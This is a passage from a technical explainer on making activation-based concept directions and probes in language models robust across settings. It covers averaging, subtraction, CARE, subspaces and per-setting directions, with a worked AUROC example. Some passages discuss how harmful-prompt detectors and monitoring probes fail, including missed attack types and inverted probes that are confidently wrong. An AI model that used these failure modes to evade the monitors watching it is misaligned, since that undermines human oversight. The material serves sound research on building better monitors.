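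Adding variety can have side effects. *Beyond AUROC* found that changing a detector's reference examples to improve detection of one type of attack could make the detector miss more attacks of another type. Variety also helps only with the confounds that the added examples break up. Training on opposite-day examples, for instance, did not stop Lampinen and colleagues' factuality direction from inverting in other conversations.

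### When averaging removes a confound

Suppose the concept always adds (2, 0), and a confound changes only the second coordinate. In the home setting, the confound adds 3 to the positive examples, so the difference of means is (2, 3). The table shows the effect of averaging this direction with one from a second setting. The last two columns give the AUROC in the home setting and in a new setting where the confound adds −3, assuming scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each class.

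| Second direction | Average | Home AUROC | New-setting AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (2, 3) | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 2) | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| (2, −1) | (2, 1) | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| (2, −3) | (2, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Averaging cancels the confound only if its sign varies between settings and the positive and negative amounts balance, as they do only in the last row. If the signs vary but the amounts don't balance, weighting the settings can correct this. For example, giving (2, 3) a weight of one quarter and (2, −1) a weight of three quarters also yields (2, 0). No positive weights can do this for (2, 3) and (2, 1), because the confound is positive in both.

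The last row also shows that removing the confound lowers the AUROC in the home setting from 0.99 to 0.92, because the confound was a useful clue there.

If the confound varies in size but not in sign, averaging won't remove it, but subtraction can. The difference between (2, 3) and (2, 1) is (0, 2), which contains only the confound. Projecting that direction out of the average leaves (2, 0). This works only if the concept adds the same vector in both settings; otherwise the projection also removes part of the concept. Neither averaging nor subtraction removes a confound that is identical in every setting.

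The settings therefore have to differ in how their data is distributed. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which develops a method for learning relationships that hold across settings, points out that two random subsets of one dataset do not count as different settings. They follow the same distribution, so any confound is equally strong in both. In the paper's mathematical analysis, each sufficiently different setting rules out one more dimension of possible solutions.

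### Separating shared and specific components

*Extracting Representations in LLMs Robust to Distribution Shifts*, a 2026 workshop paper, introduces Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE). This method explicitly estimates one invariant direction for what the settings share and further directions for the variation specific to each setting.

The paper tests CARE on subject-verb agreement and harmful-prompt detection, using datasets that vary in how strongly the concept correlates with attributes of the setting. It reports that reading and steering are robust to changes in setting. It also uses the fitted model to judge whether a concept has one common representation or needs several directions. Because the researchers introduced the correlations deliberately, the results apply most clearly to confounds that are known and vary between settings. A developer may not know which confounds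 are present in ordinary data.

A rough split of this kind needs only the difference of means **d**ₑ from each setting *e*:

**s** = average of the **d**ₑ, and **r**ₑ = **d**ₑ − **s**

Here **s** is the shared part and **r**ₑ is the part specific to setting *e*. In the last row of the example above, **s** is (2, 0) and the specific parts are (0, 3) and (0, −3). The specific parts are longer than the shared one, yet the shared direction works in both settings. The lengths alone therefore do not show whether one direction is enough, so this has to be tested on held-out settings.

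Removing known confounds may not help if other features carry the same information. When Fomin removed all the features identified as shortcuts, the mean AUROC on new datasets barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.866. AUROC rose by 2.8 percentage points on one dataset and fell by 2.4 on another.

### Using several dimensions

If no single direction works well enough, a small set of dimensions may keep more of the concept while still discarding much of what changes with the setting. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) studied prompts that teach a task through examples. Within a low-dimensional subspace, activations clustered by task (score 0.411) but not by prompt format (−0.007). The paper does not claim that the subspace would hold up under changes beyond controlled rewrites of the prompt.

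*Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models use such a subspace. The researchers replaced one text's component in the subspace with another text's and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The output changed much more when the two texts differed in meaning than when they had the same meaning. This is better evidence than clustering alone because it shows that the subspace affects what the model writes.

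A subspace gives each text several scores, so the developer needs labelled examples to learn how to combine them. More dimensions also make it easier to fit confounds. For steering, the developer has to choose a direction within the subspace, and a stable direction may have a weaker effect, as Opiełka and colleagues found with concept vectors.

### A separate direction for each setting

Sometimes no shared direction can exist because the label depends on the setting. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) gives the example of hospitals that use different criteria to diagnose pneumonia. The same X-ray can then have different correct labels, so no feature of the image can predict the diagnosis equally well everywhere. Likewise, if two companies disagree about which requests are harmful, no direction can match both sets of labels on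 the disputed requests.

Slavutsky and Blei point out that an average of predictions from known settings describes only those settings, so predicting in a new one requires an assumption about how settings vary. In their basic model, each setting shifts every score by a constant, and the best prediction of a yes/no label in a new setting then uses only the shared score. This supports using a shared direction when settings only shift the scores, but the model does not cover cases where the direction rotates or inverts.

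Extracting a separate direction for each setting avoids these compromises, and it may need few examples because Checkervarty's probes learned each kind of conversation quickly. But the developer then has to identify the setting of every text. Running all the directions on every text avoids this step but adds false alarms. For example, six directions that each flag 1% of harmless text could together flag up to 6% of it.

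If no direction has been extracted for a setting, text from that setting needs a fallback, such as a second classifier. Kramár and colleagues sent prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash when the probe's score was uncertain. They sent about 8% of prompts and got a lower weighted error than with the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide. This method can correct uncertain scores, but a probe whose direction has inverted can be confidently wrong, and those prompts are never sent to Gemini.
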